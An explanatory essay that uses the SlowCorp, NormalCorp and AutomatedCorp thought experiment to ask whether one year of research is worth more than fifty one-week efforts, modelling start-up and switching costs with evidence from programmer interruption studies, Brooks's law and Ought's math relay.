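# Whether one year of AI research is worth more than fifty one-week efforts

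## What exactly is being compared when one year is set against fifty weeks?

AI companies employ researchers to find better ways to build AI systems, and AI now does a growing part of that research. Forecasters want to know how much faster the field would move if AI did all of it, because faster research yields better AI, which could speed up research further. Nonprofit evaluators already try to measure the early stages. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models.

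Full automation has no precedent to measure, so forecasters compare imagined groups that have very different amounts of time. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) makes such a comparison between three companies. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote most of the piece and made its numerical guesses, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster, helped with the writing. An intuition pump is a thought experiment that helps people with a judgement they find hard to make directly. The hard judgement here concerns a company whose researchers are all fast AI copies, so Greenblatt and Lifland consider the reverse case and ask how badly an ordinary company would do with far less time than real companies have.

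| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial time for AI research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Staff quality | Median of a leading AI company | Mixed, as at a leading AI company after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computation | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

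NormalCorp represents a leading AI company of the near future. Its staff include a core of about 300 experienced people and perhaps a fifth of the thousand best in the field, but most are the people a company can hire in a few years of hard recruiting. SlowCorp has one week, a fifth of NormalCorp's headcount and nobody above the median. AutomatedCorp represents a company with 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best humans and fifty times as fast, so it gets fifty years of work done in one calendar year.

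An H100 is an Nvidia processor for training and running AI models, and one running for a year supplies one H100-year of computation. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) uses the H100 as a common unit for chips of all makes, so a chip that performs 2.3 times as many operations counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, the highest central estimate for the five developers it covers. NormalCorp has nearly six times as much. That is close to the ten million or so that Kokotajlo and Lifland projected for the leading company in 2027 in *Takeoff Forecast* (2025). They expected that company to be able to run 200,000 automated researchers on a small part of its capacity.

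The companies with more time have fewer chips, so all three have the same total computation (with a year rounded to fifty weeks). SlowCorp's 800 people supply 16 person-years of labour in their week, while NormalCorp's staff supply 4,000 and AutomatedCorp's copies supply ten million. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week, and uses that guess to judge how far ahead of NormalCorp AutomatedCorp would be.

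### Time, hands and speed

A bakery trying to make a better loaf with the oven it already owns illustrates how these companies differ. One baker tries a recipe, tastes the result, changes the amount of yeast and tries again. Each trial uses what she learned from the last, so her progress depends on how long she can keep going without a break, which is her serial time. Bringing in nine more bakers for the same week adds parallel labour. The bakery can then try ten recipes a day instead of one, but no baker can draw on more than a week of tasting. A baker who did fifty hours of thinking in every hour on the clock would have a serial speed of fifty, and in one week could do the thinking that would take a colleague most of a year. The better loaf from the same oven corresponds to algorithmic progress, which is improvement in AI from better methods, with computing power held fixed.

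A training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, doesn't finish sooner because the researchers think faster, just as dough rises no faster for a quick-witted baker. Taken literally, the comparison would let AutomatedCorp spend five of its fifty years on a single run with 50,000 chips. A real company with fast AI researchers would have to fit the same run into a tenth of a calendar year, on 2.5 million chips. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore that advantage, along with any trouble SlowCorp would have in spreading its computation over 500 million chips at once. That leaves a comparison of people's time. The factor of fifty for the AI researchers is not all serial speed in the strict sense, because Greenblatt counts a factor of three for working around the clock. The remaining factor of about seventeen covers faster thinking and better coordination together.

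Researchers who measure the effect of today's AI tools separate faster work from more workers in the same way. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written after Anthropic reported a large productivity gain from its Mythos model, defines a fourfold serial acceleration as the benefit of having every employee work four hours for each hour that passes. A fourfold parallel acceleration is the benefit of having a company four times as large, which Redwood Research considers worth much less. Kwa (2026) makes the same distinction and estimates that coding agents were giving Anthropic's researchers a serial gain of about 2.5 in the second quarter of 2026. Redwood Research had guessed about 1.55 in April. AutomatedCorp's factor of fifty is far above both estimates, so forecasters rely on imagined companies.

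### The caveat about a single week

Greenblatt and Lifland point out a weakness in the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. They write that a year "might be a more natural timescale for humans doing work than 1 week", because people need time to get started and lose time when they change tasks. A person's output in a year may therefore be "more than 50x more than what you could do in a week". If so, SlowCorp does badly partly because a week is an awkward length for human work, and the comparison overstates the value of serial time itself.

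Greenblatt and Lifland say readers can try to ignore these disadvantages, give SlowCorp two weeks with the same total computation, or ask how long SlowCorp's staff would take to match NormalCorp. The two weeks are a round figure, for which they cite no measurement. They also note that, for the same reasons, fifty years might be worth more than fifty times as much as one year, though Greenblatt expects the effect to be stronger between a week and a year because of how people work.

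The claim is easier to examine in symbols. Let Y(t) be what one team produces in t unbroken weeks, with as much computation as it can use. The caveat then says:

Y(50) > 50 × Y(1)

The figure of fifty compares labour, not the two companies' total progress. Greenblatt's guess implies that NormalCorp makes at least ten times as much total progress as SlowCorp, if NormalCorp advances evenly through its year. Ten is well below fifty, even though NormalCorp also has five times the staff. But SlowCorp receives a whole year's computation in its one week, and Greenblatt's guess allows for the possibility that those chips make up for some of the missing labour. The guess of ten is therefore not evidence for or against the caveat.

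### Three comparisons behind one phrase

Comparing one year with fifty weeks can mean at least three things, which differ in how much labour each side involves and how often someone has to start.

| Comparison | Labour on the short side | Labour on the long side | Beginnings on the short side | Beginnings on the long side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The same team gets a week or a year | 1 team-week | 50 team-weeks | 1 | 1 |
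| (b) Fifty people work a week each, or one person works a year | 50 person-weeks | 50 person-weeks | 50 | 1 |
| (c) One person works fifty scattered weeks or one unbroken year | 50 person-weeks | 50 person-weeks | 1, then 49 returns | 1 |

The caveat concerns the same team with a shorter or longer deadline. Under either deadline, the team goes through one start-up period before it produces anything useful. A new baker who needs two days to learn the oven needs them whether she stays for a week or a year, but they take up a much larger share of the week. Diminishing returns to time have the opposite effect. If she fixes the worst faults of the recipe first, her fortieth week will improve it less than her second.

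An isolated week also differs from a week in the middle of a year. By November, NormalCorp's staff have ten months of results to build on, which SlowCorp's staff never have. Forecasters often avoid this problem by comparing weeks with weeks. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, define the speed-up from AI as the number of weeks without AI help that would equal one week with it. Both kinds of week occur at a company whose research is already under way. SlowCorp has only its single week, which must include the work of getting started.

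Fifty people working for a week each supply as much labour as one person working for a year, so the question is whether the year is worth more than the fifty weeks together. On the short side, fifty people must each learn the problem, instead of one. There are also losses unrelated to getting started. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a second team doing the same research adds almost nothing, since a second copy of a discovery is nearly worthless, and that some steps must wait for earlier ones however many people are available. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of extra engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they must find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

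The fifty workers have advantages too, since they may bring fifty different ideas and the company can keep the best. The comparison depends heavily on whether they all work on one problem or take one each, and on whether they work in the same week or one after another, in a relay. A relay lasts as long as the single worker's year, and each person can build on the previous person's notes, so it loses only what the notes leave out.

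Results for a single team extend to fifty separate workers only if the workers' combined output is at most the sum of what each would have produced alone. In that case, if a year yields more than fifty times as much as one week, it also yields more than the fifty separate weeks, and duplicated work widens the gap. If the workers' ideas combine into something worth more than the sum, the conclusion no longer follows.

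In the case of the interrupted worker, one person does all the work in the right order and duplicates nothing, but has to come back to it forty-nine times. Each return carries a switching cost, the time and quality lost by leaving a task and later resuming it. She has to reread her notes, get the code running again and try to remember why she ruled out the obvious approach. How much she loses presumably depends on the length of the gaps, which could be a weekend or a year, since the phrase "fifty scattered weeks" does not specify it.

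Gaps between work sessions can also help, because experiments can run during them. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* proposed a different SlowCorp, with 200,000 chips running throughout fifty years and 200 hours of work per person spread evenly over that time, or four hours a year. The commenter thought this company would do very differently from one that had 500 million chips for a single week, because a training run does not go ten times faster on ten times as many chips. In the slow version, each experiment has time to finish before the staff next meet. If we follow the instruction to set chip time aside, that benefit disappears, and four hours a year looks like a very bad way to do research, since people would spend most of each session remembering the last one. How good the schedule looks therefore depends on whether progress is limited mainly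 by computing or by people's working time.

### What the thought experiment leaves open

Greenblatt and Lifland do not specify whether SlowCorp's 800 people already know the project when their week begins. How much of the week they lose to getting started depends on this. Existing staff would know the code and the open problems and could run something useful on the first morning, while capable newcomers might spend most of the week reading. Redwood Research's definition of parallel acceleration assumes that the extra employees have the same skills and knowledge of the company as the current ones. Trammell suggests that AI copies may come close to this in practice, since each new copy can start without onboarding, using the same trained network and working notes as the others.

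Knowledge of the project is also partly a matter of tools and habits. Another commenter on the thought experiment observed that present methods suit the present ratio of people to chips. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per employee, while NormalCorp has 2,500. If AI research had developed with so many chips and so few people, it would already have automated much of the work that SlowCorp's staff would now have to do by hand. Part of SlowCorp's trouble would then be that the whole company has to adapt to unfamiliar conditions when it starts, and it could take much longer than a week for the time saved to make up for the time spent adapting.

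The other gap concerns what counts as output. Suppose a typical project takes three weeks. If only finished projects count, a team with fifty weeks finishes sixteen, while a team with one week produces nothing, so no number of one-week efforts would match the longer one. If partial progress counts, the one-week team has done a third of a project, and the fifty-week team produces about fifty times as much. Either rule can be reasonable, depending on the work, since two-thirds of a proof may be worth little but a table of failed experiments can save the next team a month.

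Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that algorithmic progress, the output that Greenblatt and Lifland have in mind, cuts the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability about sixfold each year. Because such gains multiply, an equal share for one of fifty weeks is the fiftieth root of six, or a saving of about 3.5 per cent. A company with a single week would match NormalCorp's average week if it found a saving of that size. But the yearly figure combines many separate discoveries, each of which somebody had to develop into a working method. A team that stopped on Friday with a promising, half-tested idea would have saved no computation, even if a successor with its notes could finish the job in a few days.

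## How do start-up costs make a short work period worth less than its share?

A researcher joins a project on Monday and spends the whole day reading the code and getting the experiments to run. From Tuesday she produces useful work at a steady rate. She gets four useful days from a five-day week and 249 from a fifty-week year of 250 days. The year is therefore worth about 62 one-week efforts, although it is only fifty times as long.

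The same calculation works for any start-up cost. If T is the length of the period in days, s the start-up cost in days and r what she produces on a useful day, her output is

Y(T) = r × (T − s) when T is longer than s, and 0 otherwise.

Dividing the year's output by the week's gives (250 − s)/(5 − s), which equals

50 + 49s/(5 − s).

Start-up takes s days and happens fifty times in fifty separate weeks but only once in a continuous year, so the year saves 49s days. Each separate week has only 5 − s useful days, so the saving is worth 49s/(5 − s) of those weeks. The daily rate r cancels out, so the result is the same for a brilliant researcher and a mediocre one with the same start-up cost.

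| Start-up cost (days) | Useful days in a week | Useful days in a year | Weeks that equal one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 250 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 249.5 | 55 |
| 1 | 4 | 249 | 62 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 247.5 | 99 |
| 4 | 1 | 246 | 246 |
| 5 | 0 | 245 | No number is enough |

Start-up costs change the ratio almost entirely by reducing the useful time in a week. As s rises from one day to four, the year loses about one per cent of its useful time and the week loses three-quarters. The ratio also becomes extremely sensitive to s as s approaches five days. At four days the year is worth 246 weeks, and at four and a half it is worth about twice as many. So when start-up costs exceed about half a week, even a fairly good measurement of s leaves a wide range of possible ratios.

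Economists already use this formula for hours of work. *Individual and Aggregate Labor Supply With Coordinated Working Times* (Rogerson, 2010) describes a worker whose h hours on the job supply only max{h − h̄, 0} hours of useful labour. The lost time h̄ can stand for commuting or, as in earlier work by Prescott and colleagues, for setting up on the job. The worker would like to spread leisure evenly over a lifetime, but the fixed loss of time favours concentrated blocks of work. If h̄ is large enough, the worker puts in substantial hours for part of life and then stops altogether instead of tapering off. Rogerson assumes the fixed loss and doesn't measure it, so the paper is a precedent for the formula but not evidence for any value of s.

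People become productive gradually, which often makes no difference to the calculation. Someone who works at half speed for two days loses one day, and s = 1 describes her correctly if she reaches full speed within the week. The simple formula is inaccurate when getting up to speed takes longer than the week. Suppose her output rises in a straight line from nothing to full speed over ten working days. She loses five days, so the year still gives her 245. But by the first Friday she has done the equivalent of 1.25 full days, so the year is worth 196 weeks. The simple formula gives zero for that week, which would make the ratio infinite.

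### Is two weeks the right correction?

Greenblatt and Lifland suggest that readers could give SlowCorp's staff two weeks to make up for these costs. For that to work exactly, two weeks must yield a fiftieth of what a year yields:

10 − s = (250 − s)/50

The solution is s = 250/49, or about 5.1 days, so two weeks is the right allowance if people need a full working week to get started. For other values of s, the right allowance is 5 + 0.98s days, or roughly a week plus the start-up cost. If people need one day, SlowCorp should get about six days, and two weeks would give it 1.8 times the useful labour it should have. If they need two and a half days, it should get about seven and a half, and two weeks would give it about 1.5 times the useful labour it should have.

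With s = 5.1, the original SlowCorp produces nothing in its single week. A reader who thinks the company would get something done in that week can't consistently accept both the simple formula and the two-week correction. Assuming a gradual climb to full speed removes the conflict. Someone who needs ten working days to reach full speed does the equivalent of five full days in two weeks, against a target of 4.9, and still gets a little done in one week. On this assumption, two weeks is a reasonable guess for people who are new to a project but too long for people who already know it.

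The correction also has to keep the total amount of computation the same. Greenblatt and Lifland fix it at 10 million H100-years, so a SlowCorp with two weeks has 250 million chips instead of 500 million. If those chips sat idle for a week while people got started, half of the computation would be wasted, and correcting for lost labour would put SlowCorp at a new disadvantage. A fair version would pause the chips until people could use them.

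Their other suggestion is to ask how long SlowCorp's staff would need to match NormalCorp, and the answer hardly depends on s. Suppose SlowCorp's staff work at a fifth of NormalCorp's rate because there are a fifth as many of them. Without start-up costs, they would need 1,250 days to match NormalCorp's year. With a start-up cost of one day on both sides, they would need 1,246, and with five days, 1,230. This correction is more robust, but readers have to imagine SlowCorp working for five years, and the thought experiment was easy to picture because it used a single week.

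### From one year to fifty

The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is also a factor of fifty. For start-up costs of a few days, the formula strongly supports Greenblatt's expectation that these costs matter less for this step than for the step from a week to a year. A start-up cost of 5.1 days, which would use up the whole week, makes one fifty-year period worth only 51 separate one-year periods.

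Fifty years can gain as much over one year as a year gains over a week only if the start-up cost grows with the period. With s = 125 days, fifty years are worth 99 single years, just as a year is worth 99 weeks when s is two and a half days, because in both cases getting started takes half of the shorter period. Some start-up costs are plausibly as large as 125 days. Learning a new field well enough to contribute to it can take months, and so can building infrastructure, such as a new system for running experiments.

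People choose work that fits the time they have, so nobody with a week would begin a task that needs 125 days of preparation. Suppose a researcher can either start after one day with the existing tools or spend 125 days building better ones that double her daily output. With a week, she uses the existing tools and gets four days' worth of results. With a year, she gets 249 days' worth with the existing tools and 250 with the better ones. With fifty years, she gets 12,499 and 24,750. If she always picks the better plan, a one-year effort is worth about 62 one-week efforts, and a fifty-year effort is worth 99 one-year efforts.

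So fifty years have a large advantage over one if there are big investments of time that a company can barely recoup in one year. This depends on what the company already has. NormalCorp's staff would inherit years of tools and training from before their year began, and if those include the better tools, the advantage in this example disappears. AutomatedCorp would then have an advantage only if there were further investments of the same size that nobody had yet had enough time to make.

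### A power law instead of a fixed cost

If there were always some larger investment worth making with more time, output per day would keep rising however long the period was. A power law describes that situation:

Y(T) = k × T^p, with p above 1.

Here k is a constant. Making the period fifty times as long multiplies output by 50^p, whatever the original length. With p = 1.1, output grows by a factor of about 74 whether the period is extended from a week to a year or from a year to fifty years.

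| Assumption | One year, in single weeks | Fifty years, in single years |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up cost of 1 day | 62 | 50.2 |
| Start-up cost of 5.1 days | The week yields nothing | 51 |
| Start-up cost of 125 days | The week yields nothing | 99 |
| Choice between existing and better tools | 62 | 99 |
| Power law with exponent 1.1 | 74 | 74 |

A fixed start-up cost of about 1.6 days would also make a one-year effort worth 74 one-week efforts, so measurements of weeks and years alone couldn't distinguish it from the power law. But the fixed cost makes a fifty-year effort worth only 50.3 one-year efforts, while the power law makes it worth 74, so evidence about short periods can't settle how much AutomatedCorp gains from long ones.

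A fixed cost clearly describes learning a codebase better than a power law does, because a person eventually finishes learning it. The power law holds only if something keeps raising output per day for decades, despite diminishing returns to time. The exponent of 1.1 is only an illustration. Anyone arguing that the same effect helps AutomatedCorp as much as it helps NormalCorp therefore has to make a claim about investments that take months or years to pay off, and can't rely only on the fact that people find a week awkward.

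### Costs that come back

Greenblatt and Lifland mention task switching alongside start-up time, but the two affect the comparison differently. If a researcher loses an hour of every eight-hour day to interruptions, she loses an eighth of her time in both a week and a year, so the ratio of her yearly output to her weekly output stays the same.

A cost that recurs each week can even lower the ratio. Suppose she needs a day to get started and then half a day every following Monday to remember where she was. An isolated week still gives her four useful days, because it contains no return. The year contains 49 returns and gives her 224.5 useful days instead of 249, so it is now worth 56 weeks instead of 62. With c for the cost of each return, the general formula is

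50 + 49(s − c)/(5 − s).

When c equals s, a year of research is worth exactly fifty one-week efforts. A researcher who forgets everything over the weekend has to start over each week, so a year gives her no advantage. The year is worth more if she can continue without repeating all of the start-up work.

Time lost to switching favours the year when short work periods require more switching per day of work. If one person works fifty scattered weeks and loses half a day each time she returns, she gets 224.5 useful days. One unbroken year gives her 249, which is worth about 55 of the scattered weeks. A small company may also have to switch more. If SlowCorp's 800 people had to cover all the jobs that NormalCorp divides among 4,000, each would have five jobs to learn, and at half a day per job they would lose half the week.

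The time it takes to get back into a project also depends on how long a person has been away. *Time Allocation and Task Juggling* (Coviello, Ichino and Persico, 2012) models a worker who divides her effort equally among all her open projects. If she puts in effort η and has A projects open, each one advances at the rate η/A. If she also forgets, the rate is η/(A + F), where the penalty F is proportional to the time a project takes from opening to completion. Opening more projects makes each one take longer, so she forgets more of the details and slows down further. The time a busy person loses to switching therefore depends partly on how many projects she has taken on.

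Coviello and colleagues fitted this model to the caseloads of 21 judges at the labour court in Milan and found a positive and statistically significant forgetting penalty. The evidence is modest because the simpler model without forgetting fitted the data about as well, and because they inferred forgetting from how quickly cases closed.

### Projects that need a minimum length

All the formulas so far count unfinished work. If only finished projects count, output rises in steps. A researcher who needs s days to start and m days per project finishes (T − s)/m projects in T days, rounded down to a whole number.

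If the start-up cost is one day and projects take half a day, she finishes eight in a week and 498 in a year, and the ratio is still 62. If projects take four days, she finishes one in a week and 62 in a year. But if they take four and a half days, she finishes 55 in a year and none in a week, so no number of separate weeks could match the year. The rounding matters much less when projects are short compared with the period. If the deadline falls at random, she is on average halfway through a project when it arrives, so the loss resembles an extra start-up cost of m/2 days at the end of the period.

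How a worker arranges her projects also matters, even if she forgets nothing and loses no time when she switches between them. In an example from Coviello and colleagues, a worker has two projects that each need ten days. If she alternates between them daily, she finishes them on days 19 and 20, an average of 19.5. If she does one and then the other, she finishes them on days 10 and 20, an average of 15. If the period ends after ten days, alternating leaves her with two half-finished projects, while doing one at a time leaves her with a complete result. Over a 250-day year filled with such pairs, the difference is small, since she finishes 24 projects by alternating and 25 by doing them one at a time. A company with little time should therefore keep few projects open, and SlowCorp could avoid part of its disadvantage that way.

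A work period can also be too short for a long computation to finish. One commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* pointed out that SlowCorp couldn't complete a normal pretraining run, the long first stage of training a language model, because such runs take more than a week. The thought experiment excludes limits of this kind. Someone replied that readers could imagine SlowCorp having NormalCorp's 10 million chips, each running fifty times as fast, so that a thirty-day run would finish in about fourteen hours. The other person in that exchange answered that SlowCorp would then also need networks fifty times better and deliveries fifty times faster, and admitted being unable to set such intuitions aside. This is a problem for the method because, if readers can't ignore these obstacles, their guesses about SlowCorp will be too low for reasons unrelated to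 people's time.

### Who pays, and how often

Whether fifty separate people lose more than one person working for a year depends on what they have to do to get started.

| Cost | How often someone pays it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the problem | Once per person | Using people who already know it; good notes |
| Agreeing who does what | Once per team, and again when members change | Keeping the team together |
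| Building shared tools and gathering data | Once per project | Doing it before the period begins |
| Remembering where the work stood | At every return | Notes; shorter gaps |

Suppose fifty people work for a week each, and each needs a day to learn the problem. Together they get 200 useful days, whether they work at the same time or one after another, compared with 249 for one person working for a year. Now suppose the day goes on building shared tools instead. If they work one after another, only the first person loses a day, and the total is 249. If they all work in the same week and have to wait for the tools, each loses a day and the total is again 200, even though the tools are built only once.

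Start-up work that involves the whole team uses the most person-days, because it occupies everyone at once. SlowCorp's 800 people have 4,000 person-days in their week, so one day of planning together uses a fifth of their time. At NormalCorp, a day of planning for the whole team uses 0.4 per cent of the year.

Handover notes reduce the time spent learning in a relay, but they take time to write. If notes cut each successor's start-up time from a day to half a day, the relay's total rises from 200 useful days to 224.5, before counting the time spent writing them. If each of the first forty-nine people spends a quarter of a day on notes, the total is about 212, still more than without them. Notes stop being worthwhile when they take longer to write than the time they save, which may happen when much of what the last person learned is hard to put into words.

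VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* describes a design for AI agents that write software in separate sessions. One agent sets up the working environment at the beginning. Each later session starts with no memory of the earlier ones, makes some progress on the code and leaves material for the next. The set-up is done only once per project, but every later session needs time to read what the last one left.

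If SlowCorp could do all its preparation before the clock starts, s would be close to zero and the ratio close to fifty. The commenter who observed that present methods suit the present ratio of people to chips argued that this prepared company is the right one to compare with AutomatedCorp. SlowCorp's shortage of resources helps to estimate AutomatedCorp's gain, because AutomatedCorp has a matching abundance. But AutomatedCorp gets no matching benefit from SlowCorp's unsuitable methods, since a sudden change in the ratio of people to chips would, if anything, slow it down too, although it would have plenty of time to adapt. A company that had always had SlowCorp's limits would have arranged its largest training runs to finish in a day. The commenter expected such a company to do far better than a SlowCorp starting from today's conditions, but couldn't imagine it in enough detail to guess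 how much it would achieve.

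## How large are start-up and switching costs in human research and programming?

Under the fixed-cost formula, if each effort loses its first half-day to start-up, a year is worth 55 one-week efforts instead of 50. So the caveat about a single week depends on whether start-up actually takes minutes, hours, days or longer.

### Minutes and hours

In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed code editor records of about 10,000 sessions by 85 programmers. They treated sessions as separate if there was a break of at least 15 minutes between them, and measured how long programmers took to make their first edit after returning. Programmers made an edit within a minute in only 10 per cent of sessions, and took more than half an hour in about 30 per cent.

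Programmers spent much of this time looking through the code. At the one company whose data recorded this, developers typically visited between two and twelve places in the program before changing anything. They resumed faster when they ended up editing the same piece of code as last time, but even then they started editing within a minute in only 35 per cent of cases.

These delays overstate how long it takes to resume work, because the logs don't show whether a programmer is trying to remember yesterday's plan or thinking about a new task. In three-quarters of the sessions where programmers opened a list of tasks or errors, they took over half an hour to make their first edit, which looks more like planning or repairing a broken set-up than remembering. Parnin and Rugaber therefore treat their figures as an upper bound. But the figures could be too low in one respect, since programmers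 may not be at full speed when they make their first edit. Parnin and Rugaber also noticed that some days began with short sessions of looking at code without changing it, followed an hour or two later by a long productive session. If every effort, whether a week or a year long, began with a single two-hour warm-up (a quarter of a working day), the year would be worth 52.6 one-week efforts.

Programmers often say it takes 15 minutes to get back into their work. Parnin and Rugaber attribute this figure to a study of software companies by van Solingen and colleagues. Parnin's later article *Programmer Interrupted* describes it as a number that "gets tossed around" and says that interviews with programmers gave a similar one. So the figure rests at least partly on programmers' own impressions of how long they take to recover. The session logs are consistent with 15 minutes, but also with a wide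 range of other figures.

The same article repeats an estimate from a diary study by Czerwinski and colleagues that interrupted tasks take twice as long. This may overstate the switching cost, because long tasks leave more time for interruptions. Interrupted tasks would therefore tend to be longer even if interruptions did no harm.

The even better-known figure of 23 minutes to recover from an interruption comes from research on how long people stay away from interrupted work. Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005), in *No Task Left Behind*, followed 24 managers, analysts and software developers at one financial services contractor for more than 700 hours and timed their activities to the second. People returned to 77 per cent of interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds, and worked on an average of 2.26 other things in between. The study didn't time how long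 they took to concentrate again once they were back.

The length of the absences also varied widely, with a standard deviation of nearly 55 minutes, so a few long ones probably raised the average, and most people probably came back sooner than the average suggests.

In an interview with Gallup, Mark gave slightly different numbers, saying that people resumed 81.9 per cent of interrupted work on the same day, after 23 minutes and 15 seconds. The paper gives 82.0 per cent for work that people were mainly responsible for, so the 23 minutes may describe only that work. *Brain-Based Tips For Sharpening Your Focus*, a notice on the website of Mark's university, UC Irvine, about a Forbes article, later presented the 23 minutes as the time needed "to fully regain focus", rather than the time before people resumed the work.

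Mark and colleagues heard about switching costs in their interviews. One worker said that after an interruption he sometimes forgot what he had been testing and tested the same thing again. But people found interruptions helpful when they concerned the task they were already working on, and one analyst described leaving a hard problem alone while still thinking about it in the background. The study doesn't show whether the losses were larger than these benefits.

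Switching can also lower the quality of work without taking any time. Sophie Leroy, a professor of business, uses the term "attention residue" for the attention that stays on one task after a person has moved to the next (UW Bothell, *Sophie Leroy*). In UW Bothell's *An ongoing study on the success of staying focused* (2024), Leroy recalls finding in 2009 that the switch affects how people engage with the second task. If a researcher starts the new task at once but thinks less clearly for an hour, neither a stopwatch nor an edit log would detect the loss. Including it in the formula would require measuring how much worse her work was and for how long.

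Even large losses of this kind don't change the ratio between a year and a week if they recur every day. The people Mark and colleagues observed had about twelve pieces of work in progress and spent an average of 11 minutes on one before they switched or someone interrupted them. NormalCorp's staff would presumably have days like this too, so their year would also be broken up. Interruptions would put SlowCorp at a disadvantage only if its staff had to switch more often than NormalCorp's.

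### Joining a project

Learning an unfamiliar project takes much longer than returning to a familiar one. The classic account is *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) by Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM. Brooks observed that newcomers to a software project need training, which takes time from the people who would otherwise be doing the work.

Brooks gives an example of three people with four months to finish a job. After two months they are behind, with nine person-months of work left, and their manager adds two newcomers. One of the original three spends a month training them. During that month only two people do useful work instead of three, and after it all five do.

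| Months after the newcomers arrive | Work done without them (person-months) | Work done with them (person-months) | Gain from two extra people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 12 | 36 | 57 | 21 |

Over one month, hiring two people slows the team. Over two months, their four person-months of labour add one person-month of output, and over a year their 24 person-months add 21. These totals leave out the time the team spends redividing the work and keeping more people informed, which Brooks also counted against adding people.

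Brooks assumed the month of training for his example. It illustrates how start-up time reduces output, but it is much weaker evidence about the size of that loss than the session logs are about resuming work. Still, start-up periods of weeks are plausible for a large codebase, and even an optimistic guess implies a large loss for a week-long project. Suppose a newcomer's output rises steadily from nothing to full speed over a month of 20 working days. In her first week she does the equivalent of five hours' work at full speed, and in a year she does 240 days' worth, so the year is worth 384 of her one-week efforts. If she needs three months to reach full speed, she does the equivalent of an hour and forty minutes' work in her first week, and the year is worth more than a thousand such weeks.

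A colleague who spends two hours answering that slower newcomer's questions loses more output than the newcomer produces in the week. The fixed-cost formula therefore overstates the output of short periods when newcomers need help, because it counts only the newcomer's own lost time. If SlowCorp's 800 people were all new to the project, they would have no one to ask and would have to work everything out from the code and documents.

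### Passing work to someone else

Fifty people who each work for a week can avoid part of this learning if each leaves good notes for the next. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans) describes an extreme version of such a relay, in which each person had ten minutes. Ought, a research organisation, ran it to test whether people can solve hard problems by splitting them into parts that can be solved without knowledge of the whole.

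The players worked on mathematical puzzles from Project Euler, a website where people solve problems by writing short programs. The first player saw only the problem. After ten minutes she passed her code and a shared document of notes to someone who hadn't seen the earlier work, and the relay continued until somebody computed the right answer. Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, spent a total of 48 hours on them and solved four.

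Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one of their players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay spent an average of 72 minutes on each problem and solved only four of the 40, which looks very inefficient. But the players were spread unevenly. Fifteen problems had five players or fewer, and so at most 50 minutes of work, and some of those might have been solved if more players had joined. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably less efficient" than the usual way of working. They didn't run a controlled comparison, and they think players might improve with practice.

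In the longest chain, forty-one players worked on one problem for ten minutes each and still failed. Their total of nearly seven hours was more than four times the upper estimate of how long one person would need. If time spent getting started were the only loss, it must have taken up an average of at least 7.8 of each player's ten minutes. That is possible, since one participant reported sometimes being handed a ten-page document and needing the whole turn to read it.

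The chain's code also contained a wrong line, which was still there when the last player finished. Ten minutes was too short for players to find the mistake in a program that other people had written. Someone working alone for an afternoon would have had time to test each part and would have remembered what each line was for. Passing work on can therefore preserve mistakes as well as waste time, and faster reading wouldn't fully solve that.

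Other attempts went better. The players solved one problem by building quickly on each other's work. On another, thirteen attempts brought the answer to within a hundred-millionth of the right value. That is close enough for many engineers, but Project Euler doesn't accept it.

The participant who described the ten-page document made the most progress when the previous player had left a clear next step. In one case this was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer can do in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Looking for a bug, however, often requires understanding both the problem and the whole program. Dividing work therefore slows it much less when it has parts that can be understood on their own. Players discovered this as they went, and some spent their turns tidying the notes and listing next steps instead of working on the problem.

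Better records can also help a lot when people return to their own work. In *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, DeLine and Parnin (2010) surveyed 371 programmers and found that they rely heavily on notes. In the same paper's laboratory test, programmers given an automatic record of what they had been doing before an interruption completed their tasks at twice the rate of those who had only their own notes. A relay whose players received such records might lose less than Ought's did.

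The relay's losses carry over to one-week turns only if the reading grows with the project. A working week contains 240 ten-minute turns, so someone who needed ten minutes to read the notes would hardly notice the delay. But suppose each week of earlier work takes half an hour to read about. The second person in a fifty-week relay needs half an hour, the fiftieth needs about three of her five days, and the relay as a whole loses 77 of its 250 working days. The loss stays small if each person rewrites the notes to keep them the same length. Whether that is possible probably depends on how much of the earlier work still matters, including the failed attempts that nobody should repeat.

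### Years of funding

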